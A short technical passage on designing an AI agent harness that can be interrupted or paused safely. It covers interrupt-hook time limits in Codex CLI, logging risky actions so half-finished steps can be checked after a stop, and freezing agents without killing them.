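A harness may have little time to save anything once a stop begins. *Interrupt Hooks and Task @ Mentions in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex can run a user's script when interrupted. The script gets one second by default and three at most, and it doesn't run when an interrupt stops a subagent. It also can't determine whether the interruption came before a file edit or during one. The harness should therefore record each risky action before it begins and again when it ends. After a stop, any action with a recorded start but no recorded end needs checking,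 and possibly a compensating action, before anyone retries it.

When it isn't clear that the work has to end, the harness can pause it instead. It blocks new spawns and model calls but keeps every agent's context, so a false alarm only delays the work. Linux can also freeze the programs in a control group without killing them. But a pause doesn't stop jobs on other services, and connections may time out, so the harness has to check the state of outside work before it lets the agents continue.
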